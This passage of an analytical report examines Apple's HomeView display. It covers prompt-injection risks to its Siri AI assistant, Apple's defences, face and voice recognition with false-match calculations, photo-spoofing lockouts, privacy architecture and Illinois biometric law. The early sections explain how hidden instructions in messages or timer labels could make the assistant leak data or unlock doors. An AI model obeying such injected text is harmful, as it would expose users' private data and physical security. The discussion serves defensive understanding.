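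Willison later called a similar combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would prevent this kind of theft, but it would also make Siri AI much less useful. For example, if it could not read incoming texts, it could not find a friend's recipe or landing time.

HomeView also lets the assistant control physical devices. In its talk, Apple extends Willison's third condition from sending information to any action with side effects, and mentions control of physical devices as something an attacker may want. In a home with a connected lock, a hidden instruction could in principle make the assistant try to unlock the front door.

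### Apple's safeguards and the evidence on them

Apple's engineers told developers in June 2026 that prompt injection remained "an active research area" and that the best approach was to understand and reduce the risk. They cited Willison's trifecta by name and said Siri AI used some of the safeguards they described.

The most dependable safeguards apply to the assistant's actions, because they can still work when the model follows a false instruction. Before Siri AI carries out an action from an app, the system assesses the risk based on the type of action and the current situation. Deleting photos is riskier than starting a timer, and any action is riskier when the model has just read text from a stranger. If the risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm the action and doesn't run it if the user declines. Apple can also require someone to unlock the device first. Developers can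 make that rule stricter for their own apps but cannot weaken it.

Apple also tries to keep the model from accepting the instruction. One method, called spotlighting, puts markers around untrusted text to show the model that it comes from outside. Apple's engineers acknowledged that a cleverly written attack could overcome the markers. Another method removes sensitive details before the model receives them, so that it cannot reveal them, but a personal assistant often needs those details to answer. Siri AI combines spotlighting with confirmation prompts, according to Nonstrict's transcript of another June session.

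Even a seemingly harmless action like setting a timer can be part of an attack, because timers can have labels. A hidden instruction could make the model write further instructions in a label. When the user later asks which timers are running, the model reads the attacker's instructions again. Apple's system is meant to recognize such cases by considering what the model has read as well as the action it is about to take.

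Confirmation works only if people read what they are confirming. Someone who is cooking may tap a button on HomeView just to clear the screen, and frequent prompts would make that more likely. Confirmation also does not help when an attack changes an answer without triggering an action. If a false message causes Siri AI to report that a friend's flight lands at nine instead of seven, the user gets the wrong time and never sees a prompt.

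The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns an earlier version of Apple Intelligence. In April, Milan's *Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2026) reported that security researchers had manipulated Apple's on-device model in 76% of attempts. ThreatCluster's *Apple Intelligence Faces 76% Success Rate in Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) identifies them as RSAC Research. They used unusual characters to disguise text designed to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple released fixes in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

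The 76% figure shows how easily a determined attacker could steer an Apple model only a year before HomeView went on sale. It does not estimate the risk to HomeView users, because Siri AI has newer models and can ask for confirmation before it acts. When Apple announced Siri AI in June, Scientific American noted that no independent researchers had yet tested it in real-world use. A useful test would be to send hostile texts to a paired iPhone, ask HomeView ordinary questions, and count how often Siri AI changes its answer or attempts an action that nobody requested.

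## How HomeView recognizes people and decides whose data to show

HomeView must identify the person asking before it can search anyone's messages. It compares their face or voice with those of up to six people who have set themselves up on the device. It also checks that the person's iPhone or iPad is at home, because a face match from an ordinary camera is weak protection for private messages.

### Enrolment and matching

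Face recognition begins with enrolment, when a person gives the system examples of their face for later comparison. Apple has said little about this step on HomeView. *Apple HomeView Anti-Spoofing Lockout Explained* (Blake, 2026) says an iPhone needs iOS 27.2 to set up the display. It is unclear how many images HomeView takes or from which angles.

Amazon has described the process on its own displays in more detail. The user holds several poses, and the software turns the images into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the features of the face. According to Amazon Science, the system makes one vector for each angle. It keeps the images so that it can calculate new vectors when Amazon updates the recognition software, and users don't have to enrol again.

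When someone approaches, a system of this kind converts the new image into a vector and compares it with each stored one. It chooses the person with the closest vector, but only if the match passes a threshold set by the manufacturer. A strict threshold reduces false matches, in which the system mistakes one person for another, but makes the device more likely to fail to recognize a parent who is looking down at a chopping board. HomeView almost certainly works in the same general way.

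Voice matching follows the same steps with recorded speech. It helps when a cook has both hands in a bowl and is facing away from the screen, while face matching lets the display change before anyone speaks. When the camera on Google's Nest Hub Max sees two enrolled people at once, the device uses voice to tell which of them asked the question. HomeView also has to tell who is speaking when several people are in view. Tom's Guide's *I customized my Apple HomeView screen in minutes*, published on 30 November, confirms that the released product shows a person's profile when it recognizes either their face or their voice.

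HomeView has a Center Stage camera, a type Apple uses to keep people in the frame during video calls. On the morning of the announcement, Nicolas (2026) reported in *HomeView* that a developer known as pdfu had found files describing the camera in a test version of macOS 26.7. The files mentioned a Sony sensor and functions for detecting faces, pets and the position of other devices. Apple was working on these functions, but some may be missing from the device it sold.

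Charlton (2026) reported in *HomeView Touts These 5 Privacy Features* that each of the six people gets a separate Home Screen with their own apps and widgets. Apple has not explained why it set the limit at six. Amazon lets up to ten people enrol on an Echo Show, so the limit is probably not a technical necessity.

### Why a face match alone is weak proof

Face ID, which unlocks most recent iPhones, measures much more than an ordinary camera can by projecting thousands of invisible dots onto a face to map its depth and taking an infrared image. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million. After five failed attempts, the phone requires a passcode.

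A printed photograph lacks the depth that Face ID measures. HomeView's camera records a flat image, in which a good photograph can look very much like the person it shows. Software can check for signs of a fake, but it has less information than Face ID does.

The setting also makes recognition harder. Face ID works best when the face is 25 to 50 cm away, but someone walking into a kitchen may be several metres from the display and turned to one side. Face ID also works in complete darkness because it supplies its own infrared light, while an ordinary camera depends on the light in the room. Amazon's *Alexa Doesn’t Recognize You on Your Echo Show* lists dark rooms, sideways angles and a changed appearance among the reasons its displays fail to recognize people. The same conditions apply to HomeView's camera.

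Even Face ID can mistake one relative for another. Apple warns that false matches are more likely between twins, between siblings who look alike and among children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. To exploit this on a phone, a sibling first has to get hold of the phone, whereas HomeView is already within reach on a counter in the home they share.

On the day of the announcement, John Gruber of Daring Fireball asked Apple about HomeView's use of a camera to recognize people. *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026) quotes his observation that other Apple products, notably the folding iPhone Duo, did not let people unlock them with the camera alone. It seemed odd that Apple would rely on an ordinary camera to open someone's messages in a kitchen if one was not good enough to unlock a phone in October 2026.

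Phones and HomeView face different risks. A thief can steal a phone in public, and unlocking it may give access to the owner's bank account and messages. HomeView stays indoors and shows a limited set of apps. Apple's representatives told Gruber that the company presumes the home to be "a safe space", and Gruber thought this reasonable. They also said HomeView does not rely on the camera alone.

### What the phone adds

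According to Gruber's account, HomeView recognizes someone by face or voice only if that person has a registered personal device, meaning an iPhone or iPad linked to them as a HomeView user. The device must meet three conditions:

- It supports Apple Intelligence.
- It is on the home's Wi-Fi network.
- Its owner has unlocked it recently.

Blake (2026), in *Apple’s New HomeView Needs an iPhone 15 Pro or Newer*, points out that Apple's fine print requires an iPhone or iPad. An Apple Watch does not meet this requirement, even though many people wear one all day and leave their phone in another room.

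Jadhav (2026) reported this division of work five days before the announcement, writing in *Apple plans face and voice recognition for smart home hub* that the device would use face and voice recognition for personalization and leave stronger authentication to the iPhone.

HomeView recognizes people by face, which is a use of biometrics, the measurement of bodily features to tell people apart. AppleInsider's *No biometrics are needed for HomeView to show a user's personal data* (2026) seems to contradict this, but the headline makes sense if "biometrics" means a secure check such as Face ID on the display itself. AppleInsider writes that personal content appears if HomeView "recognizes you", and that it relies on the user's other Apple devices to do so. HomeView therefore uses biometrics to identify people but depends on the phone for authentication, and the owner may have unlocked that phone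 with Face ID or a passcode.

Gruber describes the phone as a second factor, meaning an additional proof of identity required alongside the first. The comparison is fair but makes HomeView sound slightly more secure than it is. When a bank sends a code to a customer's phone, the customer has to read it and type it in for that login, whereas HomeView requires no action on the phone at the time of a request. The owner may have unlocked the phone earlier for another reason and left it charging upstairs.

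It is unclear how recently the owner must have unlocked the phone. If the limit were two minutes, people would constantly have to fetch their phones, which would defeat the purpose of a display they can use with floury hands. If it were several hours, a phone unlocked at breakfast could still meet the condition at lunchtime.

The iPad raises a different problem because families are more likely to share one and leave it at home. If a father registers the family iPad as his personal device and his son unlocks it to play a game, the iPad could meet Apple's stated conditions of being present and recently unlocked while the father is at work. Someone would still have to pass for the father in front of the camera, but the iPad would no longer be evidence that he was there. The father could avoid this by registering a phone that he carries with him.

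### How often a stranger might match

Adding people to a face recognition system makes a false match more likely, because the system compares each visitor with everyone enrolled. Apple's one-in-a-million figure for Face ID applies to "a single enrolled appearance". Apple has given no such figure for HomeView, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Let *f* be the chance that a stranger falsely matches one particular person. The chance of not matching that person is 1 − *f*. If the six comparisons are independent, the chance of matching none of the six people is (1 − *f*)^6, so the chance of matching at least one is:

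1 − (1 − *f*)^6

If *f* is one in 10,000, a system with six people enrolled would falsely match about 0.06% of strangers, or roughly one in 1,700. That is almost six times the rate with one person enrolled. With ten people, the most that Amazon allows, the rate would be about 0.1%.

Even a small risk adds up in a house that many people visit. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of 100 different strangers matches somebody.

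| Chance of a false match in one comparison | One stranger matches one of six people | At least one of 100 strangers does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0006% | 0.06% |

The calculation assumes that the six comparisons are independent, which they would not be in a real family. A visitor who looks like one brother is more likely to look like the other, and a visitor who falsely matches both is counted only once. The chance that a stranger matches anybody is therefore slightly lower than the formula suggests.

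HomeView is much more likely to mistake a visitor for a relative than for a stranger. Suppose it has a one in 50 chance of mistaking a woman for her sister, 200 times the chance for a stranger. If the sister lives in the house and is enrolled but the woman is not, a visit carries a risk of about 2%, and comparisons with the other five people add almost nothing. The mistake is also likely to recur, because the sisters will look just as similar next time. Enrolling both should help, because each woman's own enrolled face would then be a closer match than her sister's.

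The phone conditions reduce the risk of releasing private data by an amount that depends on who is at home. If everyone has taken their phones to work, HomeView shows no personal data to a burglar or a dog walker, however closely they resemble a household member. If the matching person's phone meets the conditions during half of all visits, the risk from a stranger falls from 0.06% to 0.03%. Guests mostly come when their hosts are home, so the reduction for them is probably smaller.

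Requiring a person's phone to be on the home network and recently unlocked does little to keep their data from a relative who lives in the house. A mother might unlock her phone at seven, put it down and take a shower. If her adult daughter then walks into the kitchen and HomeView misidentifies her as her mother, it will show her the mother's messages, because the phone is on the network and was recently unlocked.

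For the same reason, Apple's assumption that the home is safe accounts for strangers better than for the people who live there. A jealous partner or a curious teenager is more interested in someone's messages than most burglars are, is usually in the house at the same time as that person's phone, and has plenty of photographs of that person.

### Photographs and the three-strike rule

HomeView has software to detect spoofing, the use of a photograph or other fake to fool it. Blake reported on 4 November that the display calculates a "liveliness score" for a face, citing an analysis by pdfu, the developer who found the camera files. Checking whether a camera is looking at a living person is usually called liveness detection. With an ordinary camera, such software may look for small movements or for the glare and edges of a printed picture. It is unclear how HomeView calculates its score.

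After three suspected spoof attempts against one person's profile, HomeView stops showing that person's data until they authenticate on their iPhone. In all other cases, the phone only has to be present and recently unlocked. The stricter requirement prevents a housemate with a photograph from continuing to try just because the owner's phone is upstairs.

The rule limits failed attempts but has no effect once an attempt succeeds. If the software detected a photograph 90% of the time, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 27% chance of success within three tries. At 99%, the chance would be about 3%. Using the same photograph each time might lower these chances, because the software would probably reject it for the same reason, while using a video of the person moving might raise them.

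According to pdfu, the protection is active in version 27.2 of HomeView's software. Apple was also developing waiting times for repeated lockouts, but they were not yet active when Blake described them. The owner could clear the first lockout immediately, but would have to wait one hour after the second, four hours after the third and eight hours after any further one. The lockout count would fall by one for every eight hours without a new lockout.

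Suppose a man is locked out for the third time at noon on Saturday. He can authenticate again at 4 p.m. By 8 p.m. the count has fallen from three to two, so another lockout then would count as the third and bring another four-hour wait. If he isn't locked out again, the count reaches zero at noon on Sunday.

Longer waits would hinder an attacker, but they would also make pranks possible. A boy could hold up pictures of his sister until HomeView stopped showing her calendar for the rest of the day, though the harm would be small because she would still have it on her phone. The risk of such pranks may be why HomeView has no equivalent of the iPhone's final lockout, which forces the owner to reset the device. A reset would also disrupt the whole household because of repeated attempts on one person's profile.

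Apple had not documented either feature when Blake wrote, and the account is based on one developer's reading of the software. That reading is good evidence that Apple built the check, but it does not show how well the check works against a photograph.

### When HomeView is unsure

HomeView will sometimes fail to recognize someone it should, and must then identify them another way. The best evidence of how it does this comes from five messages in Apple's software. MacRumors published them in August 2026, before the device had a name, in *Home Hub Code Hints at Face-Based Profile Switching*. The code called the sensing of nearby people "ambient sensing". The table summarizes the messages and gives a likely cause for each.

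| Likely cause | What the message tells the user to do |
|---|---|
| HomeView cannot identify the person | Select yourself in Control Center |
| The person has not switched on Personal Content | Tap your name in Settings and turn it on |
| HomeView hears a voice it cannot identify | Come in front of the device and ask again |
| The camera has not seen the person for some time | Ask again in front of the camera |
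| Ambient sensing is off | Select yourself in Control Center and temporarily allow ambient sensing |

People can select themselves in Control Center, the panel of quick settings on Apple's devices. Anyone can tap anyone else's name there, which would be a serious weakness without a further check. The device seems to make one, because the last message is a request to make a selection and then allow sensing so that the device can verify it. Tapping a name would then work like typing a username, which tells the system whom to check for without proving the user's identity.

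The two messages about the camera suggest that Apple relies more on faces than voices. A familiar voice may be enough for someone the camera has seen recently, but after a while the person has to step into view. This would limit what someone could do with a recording of another person's voice.

These messages came from test software, and Apple may have changed them before the release. At least one seems to have remained. When Blake described the anti-spoofing check in November, he mentioned HomeView's "usual prompt" for an unrecognized speaker to step in front of the device, which closely matches the August message about an unknown voice. It is less certain that the selection in Control Center and the temporary use of ambient sensing remained.

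A family member who wants less personal information on the shared screen could presumably leave Personal Content off. The setting appears under each person's name, so one parent could turn it on while the other left it off. Leaving it off would be safer than relying on HomeView to tell them apart, but it would remove most of the reason for setting up a personal profile.

### Sharing one screen

The household screen is a safe fallback when HomeView doesn't recognize somebody, because it lets guests play music and look at shared photo albums but reveals little about any one person. Showing it to an owner by mistake wastes a few seconds, which is a smaller problem than showing a guest the owner's personal screen, where the guest may read something private.

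Choosing whose screen to show is harder when HomeView recognizes two people in the room. Apple says the choice depends partly on who touched the display last, but it has not listed the other factors. Touch is a sensible clue because it is deliberate. Someone who taps a recipe is probably using the display, while the other person may only be walking past. The person tapping is also close to the camera, which should make their face easier to match.

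A touch doesn't identify the person using the display, and it soon stops being evidence that the same person is still there. If someone opens a message and leaves the room, the display has to return to the household screen before another person, possibly a child, uses it. It is unclear how quickly HomeView hides a personal screen in that situation, and for a family the delay could matter more than the false-match rate.

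People nearby may also see or hear someone's data even when HomeView recognizes that person correctly. A man reading his messages on a wall display can't easily turn the screen away from the friend beside him, and people in the next room may hear a spoken answer.

The layout gives some protection because HomeView shows only a few large items until someone comes closer. Users can further reduce the risk by choosing what appears on the display. Tom's Guide explains how to rearrange apps, add widgets and silence alerts. Someone planning a surprise party might keep the weather and a timer on their personal screen and read messages on their phone. A person who shares a home with someone they fear would do better to keep personal content off HomeView altogether, because checking who is in front of the display doesn't stop others from looking at it.

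### Children and people without a suitable phone

Under the conditions Apple described to Gruber, a child without a compatible iPhone or iPad cannot become a recognized user, and neither can a grandparent with an iPhone 14 or an Android phone. They can use the household screen, but HomeView will not automatically show them their own calendar or photos.

Apple's announcement left it unclear whether someone with an older iPhone could still get a personal screen, but Apple's representatives told Gruber that a person needs a suitable registered device to be recognized at all. Blake likewise concluded that HomeView would not recognize family members whose phones don't support Apple Intelligence.

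An iPad may be the easier option for a child, since many children have one before they have a phone. It has to be recent enough to support Apple Intelligence, and a hand-me-down often won't be. The child would also need to keep it on the home network and unlock it occasionally.

Household members without a profile may be among the most likely to open someone else's, because the camera still captures their faces. If HomeView has no stored face for a ten-year-old girl, it can still compare her with the six people whose faces it has stored, and the closest may be her older sister. A threshold should prevent a match in most cases. But Apple's warning about siblings and young children applies even to Face ID, which has extra sensors, and it would be surprising if an ordinary camera did better.

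This is a drawback of tying recognition to expensive phones. Apple could let a child enrol a face without giving the child access to any messages, which would help HomeView tell the sisters apart. But Apple would then collect face data from more children, and some parents would reasonably prefer that it didn't.

### Recognition on Amazon's and Google's displays

Amazon's equivalent, Visual ID, is available on several Echo Show displays. It recognizes faces on the device itself and shows material from the person's Alexa profile, such as calendars and reminders, according to Amazon's *What Is Visual ID on Echo Show?*. Enrolment is voluntary, and people can pause recognition by pressing the button that turns off the microphones and camera.

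According to Digital Trends, a child with a profile can also enrol, starting by saying "Alexa, learn my face". Amazon's instructions do not require each person to have a recent phone in the house, so its displays can recognize a whole family when HomeView would recognize only some of its members. However, this means Amazon's displays have to rely more on the face match.

Google says on its help page that Face Match, the face recognition on its Nest Hub Max, "is not a security feature". It warns that the display may not distinguish a person from a photograph, and may mistake a household member for someone who looks very similar. Google still uses Face Match to show upcoming calendar events when a recognized person walks by.

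Users must also set up Voice Match, which Google uses to tell which of two people asked a question. It doesn't require the person's phone to be in the house, so a photograph of an absent owner could bring up that owner's appointments on a Nest Hub Max. On HomeView, the same photograph should reveal nothing if the owner has taken their registered device to work.

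## What Apple promised about privacy and what the promises cover

Apple's privacy promises for HomeView protect people better from Apple, advertisers and hackers than from others in the house. Apple has explained in detail how the display isolates its camera's images, but has said much less about how to delete an enrolled face. Guests may not realize that the camera is scanning their faces.

### The claims and whom they keep out

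Apple made most of its privacy claims at the launch on 13 October. The Reuters report on KSL includes the claims about the chip, storage, the home network and marketing. Apple's press release, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple unveils Apple HomeView* (2026), adds that personal content "stays private from others". The table shows whom each promise mainly protects against and the largest gap it leaves.

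| Apple's claim | Whom it mainly keeps out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HomeView processes encrypted user data in a walled-off part of its chip | Hackers and Apple | Data that a request sends to a server |
| HomeView stores no private data | A thief or later owner of the display | Face and voice models, which it does store |
| A person's iPhone must be on the home network | Guests and intruders while the owner is out with the phone | Anyone at home at the same time as the phone |
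| Apple uses none of the data for marketing | Advertisers, including Apple's own advertising business | Other uses, such as improving Siri |
| Personal content stays private from others | Residents and guests | Onlookers, and people HomeView mistakes for the owner |

### How HomeView handles a face

Shortly before HomeView went on sale, Apple published a technical account of Secure Exclaves, isolated areas of its devices that process camera and microphone data. *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the central promise that neither the main operating system, nor apps, nor Apple can access data inside an exclave. Reuters' phrase "walled-off part of the chip" could refer to either an exclave or the similarly named Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects Face ID data on an iPhone.

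Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*, and Mac OTAKARA's *常時マイク・カメラオンの時代に、Appleはいかにして「プライバシーの矛盾」を破綻させずに解決したのか？* (2026), a Japanese account of Apple's post, describe how HomeView recognizes someone:

1. At startup, the recognition exclave loads the enrolled face and voice models, and a database of identities, from a storage exclave.
2. The camera exclave looks for faces in the video and crops them. It alerts the main operating system that somebody may be there but withholds the image.
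3. The Neural Engine, the part of the chip that runs AI models, converts the face into a "print" that software can compare with the enrolled ones.
4. Another program compares the print with the database and calculates how confident it is of the match.
5. The main operating system receives the person's ID, position and confidence score, and HomeView discards the image.

Speech follows a similar route after the audio exclave removes echoes. For video, the isolated software that analyzes the camera images passes on only a name, a position and a measure of certainty. An attacker who compromises the software outside it can read those results but can't see the images.

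A hacker who controlled the main operating system could still learn from the slips who was in the kitchen and when, and after a week could probably predict when the house would be empty. Apple's promise covers images and sound, but not the fact that a particular person is at home.

The first step also qualifies the claim that HomeView stores no private data, since most people would consider a model of their face private. That wording is Reuters' paraphrase, and Apple probably meant messages, appointments and similar content. Anyone who sells a HomeView should erase it first, although the isolated storage probably makes the face models hard to extract.

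Apple has published less about enrolment and deletion. It is unclear whether HomeView keeps the original images after making a face model, as Amazon's displays do, or whether removing a person's profile also deletes the model. This matters most to a flatmate who moves out, because their face model could remain on a display in someone else's home.

According to Apple's security guide, an iPhone creates and compares Face ID data inside the Secure Enclave. HomeView's exclaves keep face data private in a similar way, but they don't make a match from its ordinary camera better proof of identity.

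### What the camera light means

A light beside a camera normally shows that the camera is on. Qureshi (2026), in *How Apple’s HomeView Keeps Your Camera and Mic Data Private*, explains that this does not work for ambient sensing because the light would stay on all day, without showing whether HomeView was waiting for a familiar face or sending video of the room.

Apple therefore uses two modes. In ambient mode, images and sound stay inside the exclaves. In active mode, which a video call requires, the main operating system receives the full video and the light must be on. On HomeView, a program called the Exclave Indicator Controller operates the light directly. It releases the video only after confirming that the light is bright enough and has been on long enough for people to notice.

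The camera can therefore be on while its light is off. A guest who sees the light off may assume that the camera is inactive while HomeView is comparing the guest's face with those of up to six residents.

Apple lists protected indicators for both the camera and the microphone on the iPhone 18 Pro models and iPhone Duo, but only for the camera on HomeView. It is unclear whether people near HomeView get the same guarantee about its microphone.

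### How the exclaves resist hackers

Mac OTAKARA describes several barriers that an attacker would still have to get past after taking over HomeView's main operating system. One of them, the Secure Page Table Monitor, controls which software can use each part of the device's memory. It has higher privileges than the main operating system and blocks that system from the memory the exclaves use.

Exclaves can exchange only fixed types of information, mostly along routes that the system sets up at startup. The program that creates these routes then deletes itself, so an attacker cannot use it to open new ones. The Neural Engine also clears its working memory when it switches to an exclave's task.

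The exclaves depend on the main operating system for processing time. An attacker could probably stop face recognition by withholding that time, but this would do much less harm than spying on the family.

Apple also used formal verification to prove mathematically that the small core of the exclaves' operating system matches its specification. The proof rules out many programming errors in that core, but it does not cover the camera and recognition software that runs on top of it. Tsai (2026), in *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights*, quotes the description of an upcoming conference talk in which the security researcher Stefan Esser is due to present flaws in exclaves that affect the indicator lights on Apple devices.

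### What leaves the home

HomeView keeps face images inside the display, but a question to Siri AI can send other information out of the home, including text from messages, which goes to Private Cloud Compute. Siri AI also searches the web when a question needs current information. According to Apple's privacy page, such requests carry a random identifier instead of the user's account, and Apple may receive the user's location.

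If HomeView follows the usual rules for Apple's Maps service, Maps receives the demonstration's search for a farmer's market and the user's location under a random identifier, then replaces the exact location with a rougher one within 24 hours. A random identifier hides the user's name but not the content of a request, and a question about "my sister Anna's flight from Leeds" may be enough to identify the person who asked it.

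Apple also uses some requests to improve Siri. By default, it keeps no audio recordings but does use computer-generated transcripts. It receives details such as the names of contacts and favourite musicians, which help Siri understand the user. People can choose to let Apple store and review their audio and their history in the Siri app.

Users can delete this material from Apple's servers, except for requests more than six months old and the small sample that Apple has reviewed. Apple may keep those because it no longer links them to the user's identifier.

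On the same page, Apple says that it cannot access Siri AI data in Private Cloud Compute. Both statements can be true if the transcripts reach Apple by another route, but Apple does not explain which requests produce them. A transcript of the question "What did Anna say about Friday?" reveals little unless it includes the answer.

A shared display also raises the question of whose settings apply when a guest asks Siri AI something. Apple (2025) says in its general privacy policy that its products include data notices, which people can read before using a feature or later in settings. A HomeView owner can look there for any rules on guests' requests and enrolled faces.

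### Marketing and the length of conversations

Apple told Reuters that it uses none of the data for marketing, including its own advertising. Kaiann Drance described the policy as "not building a marketing profile". Asking for a soup recipe should therefore not affect the ads someone sees in the App Store.

It is less clear which data this promise includes. Many people will use HomeView to play Apple Music, which collects information about their listening habits so that it can recommend more music. These recommendations are not advertisements in the usual sense. Apple also forbids apps that connect to home equipment from using the data for anything except setting up and automating the home, but this protection depends on other companies obeying the rule.

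Siri AI's lack of follow-up questions also affects privacy, because an assistant that finds a recipe and then asks who is coming to dinner will learn more about the household than one that only finds the recipe. Lilian Rincon said the company did not want people to continue the conversation "in many, many, many turns".

This policy reduces what people are likely to reveal, but it doesn't limit what Apple can collect. Users can still prolong a conversation themselves, and iCloud will save it in their history. The policy also suits Apple's business, because the company earns $299 whether or not the buyer keeps talking.

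### What people can switch off

Personal Content and ambient sensing appear to have separate switches, based on the test-software messages that MacRumors (2026) published in August. A household can apparently leave ambient sensing off most of the time.

These controls protect different people. Turning off Personal Content keeps a user's messages off the screen, but the camera can still examine everyone who walks past. To protect guests, someone has to turn off ambient sensing or cover the lens. Guests may not know that the setting exists and would normally have to ask their host to change it, but they could see at a glance whether the lens was covered.

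With ambient sensing off, HomeView could no longer switch automatically to the right person's screen, and residents might have to select themselves and briefly allow sensing whenever they wanted personal information, so many hosts would probably leave sensing on.

Charlton notes that shared photo albums can remain open to guests, and neither switch seems to cover them. Parents may want to check an album before a babysitter or tradesperson can browse it.

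### What outsiders can check

Apple has made Private Cloud Compute easier to check than the display, but outsiders can still test some claims about HomeView by examining its behaviour. For example, they could monitor its network traffic to see whether it sends much more data than usual when people walk past. They couldn't read the encrypted data, but a steady stream the size of a video would be hard to explain. Independent developers have also found undisclosed features in Apple's software files, including the lockout Blake described for suspected photographs.

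The promise about marketing is the hardest to check because it concerns what Apple does with information after receiving it, which customers cannot observe. Evidence that Apple broke this promise would probably have to come from an employee, a regulator or a lawsuit that forced Apple to disclose its records.

### Signs of a security camera mode

Apple may be planning another use for HomeView's camera. In *HomeView security camera mode spotted in Apple's software*, Chawake (2026) reported on 2 November that HomeView Software 27.2 contains code that may be for a security camera mode. According to Digital Trends, a Reddit user found references to the mode in the software's settings files. The references suggest that the display could detect motion, stream live video and record through HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's system for home security cameras.

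Apple had not announced the feature when these reports appeared, and neither report includes confirmation from the company. The references are good evidence that Apple has worked on the mode, but companies sometimes abandon features that are already in their code.

Such a mode would change what Apple's promises mean in practice. Ambient sensing never lets video out of the exclaves, but a security camera is useful only if someone can watch its video. With HomeKit Secure Video, Apple devices in the home analyze recordings and then send them to iCloud with end-to-end encryption, so Apple can't view them. The recordings would still leave the home, and residents with access to the camera could watch the others from work. Under the exclave design, the camera light should at least be on whenever the camera is used this way.

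Biometric Update's *Apple adds facial recognition smart home features* described a plan for HomeKit cameras to identify people at the front door whom the owner had tagged in the Photos app. Visitors would not have to enrol themselves, because the owner could simply name them in a photo. If Apple brought this feature to HomeView, the display could recognize regular guests who had never consented.

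### What Illinois law requires

The United States has no general federal law on companies' use of face recognition. The state law that worries companies most is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which applies to scans of face geometry and to voiceprints. It has three main provisions that could matter for HomeView:

- Consent: before collecting a face scan, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release.
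- Retention: a company that possesses face scans must publish a schedule for destroying them. It must destroy each one when it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
- Damages: a person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are greater.

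The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue without showing any further harm. In that case, a theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass.

In 2023 the same court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan without consent was a separate violation. Under that rule, a woman whose face a display scanned on weekly visits to her brother could have claimed up to $52,000 after a year at the lower rate, although judges could award less. In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric by the same method, which would reduce her claim to $1,000. The amendment also allows electronic signatures on releases, so a company can obtain consent on a screen.

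The sums can still be large when many people sue together. If 5,000 Illinois homes had a HomeView and each hosted 20 different guests, the guests' claims would total $100 million at the lower rate. A guest's face and voice might also count separately, because the limit applies to each biometric.

### The argument about guests and children

Apple can ask residents for consent when they choose to enrol. Guests don't enrol, but HomeView still has to examine their faces to determine that they are not among the six enrolled people, so any request for consent would come too late. This includes children visiting a friend, and their parents may not know that the friend's kitchen has a HomeView.

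*Apple's Home Hub and the Ambient Biometric Trap* (Cohen, 2026) raised this objection a month before the launch. It cites a February 2026 paper by the researcher Travis Gilly, who argues that no software change could make a continuously scanning system comply with Illinois's rules on written consent and retention. Gilly's argument is stronger on consent than on retention, because HomeView discards images as soon as it has processed them and would retain nothing if it also discarded a guest's faceprint.

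Cohen also reports lawsuits against Amazon and Google over "familiar face" features on their home cameras, and says both companies have disabled these features in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. It is unclear whether Apple restricts face recognition on HomeView in any of these places.

The publisher, Forkast, credits the article to a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI wrote it. At least one of the article's examples is misleading. It uses Google's $1.375 billion settlement in Texas to suggest what private lawsuits could cost, but the state's attorney general brought that case under Texas law, and the case also covered location tracking and private browsing.

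### How the courts have treated data on a user's device

Apple would probably reply that it does not possess face data that stays on a customer's device. An Illinois appellate court accepted this argument in *Barnett v. Apple* in December 2022. The plaintiffs had used Face ID or its fingerprint equivalent, Touch ID, and alleged that Apple had collected their biometrics without the required policy and consent. The court upheld the dismissal of their case because users chose whether to turn the features on, stored the data on their own devices and could delete it at any time.

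This reasoning should protect Apple reasonably well against claims by a HomeView's owner, but it fits other people less well. A guest has not turned anything on and cannot delete anything from the host's display. Even an enrolled resident may have little control over a device that belongs to a parent or flatmate.

*Hazlitt v. Apple*, an earlier case about Apple's Photos app, is closer to the guest's situation. The plaintiffs objected that the app automatically scanned the faces in people's pictures and gave users no way to turn this off. In 2020 a federal judge in southern Illinois declined to dismiss claims that Apple possessed and collected the resulting face data, even though the scanning took place on users' devices. That was a preliminary ruling on what the plaintiffs alleged, so it did not establish that Apple had broken the law.

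Two federal decisions from 2024 favour Apple. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, a judge in Chicago dismissed similar claims about the photo app on Samsung's phones because the plaintiffs had not shown that Samsung possessed data on its customers' devices.

The other decision, *Zellmer v. Meta*, concerned a man who did not use Facebook but appeared in photographs his friends uploaded. Facebook's software made a numerical "face signature" from each face to see whether it matched a user. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Illinois law did not cover these signatures because they could not identify someone who was not a user.

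HomeView processes a guest's face much as Facebook's software processed Zellmer's. It makes a print, compares it with those of enrolled people and finds no match. Illinois courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but if they did, a guest would have a weak case even if Apple possessed the print. A guest could also point out that Zellmer's friends had deliberately uploaded photographs, while HomeView examines people who simply walk into a room.

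Apple's argument about possession could mean that its customers need written consent from their guests. The Illinois law applies to individuals as well as companies, so it might cover the display's owner if the owner is the one who collects the face data. Few people would sue a friend over a kitchen display, but a landlord or a host who rents out rooms might have more reason to worry.

No lawsuit or official inquiry about HomeView's face recognition seems to have become public in the three weeks after it went on sale. This is only weak evidence that Apple will avoid one, because people in Illinois have five years to sue.

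## How the features worked in reviewers' homes

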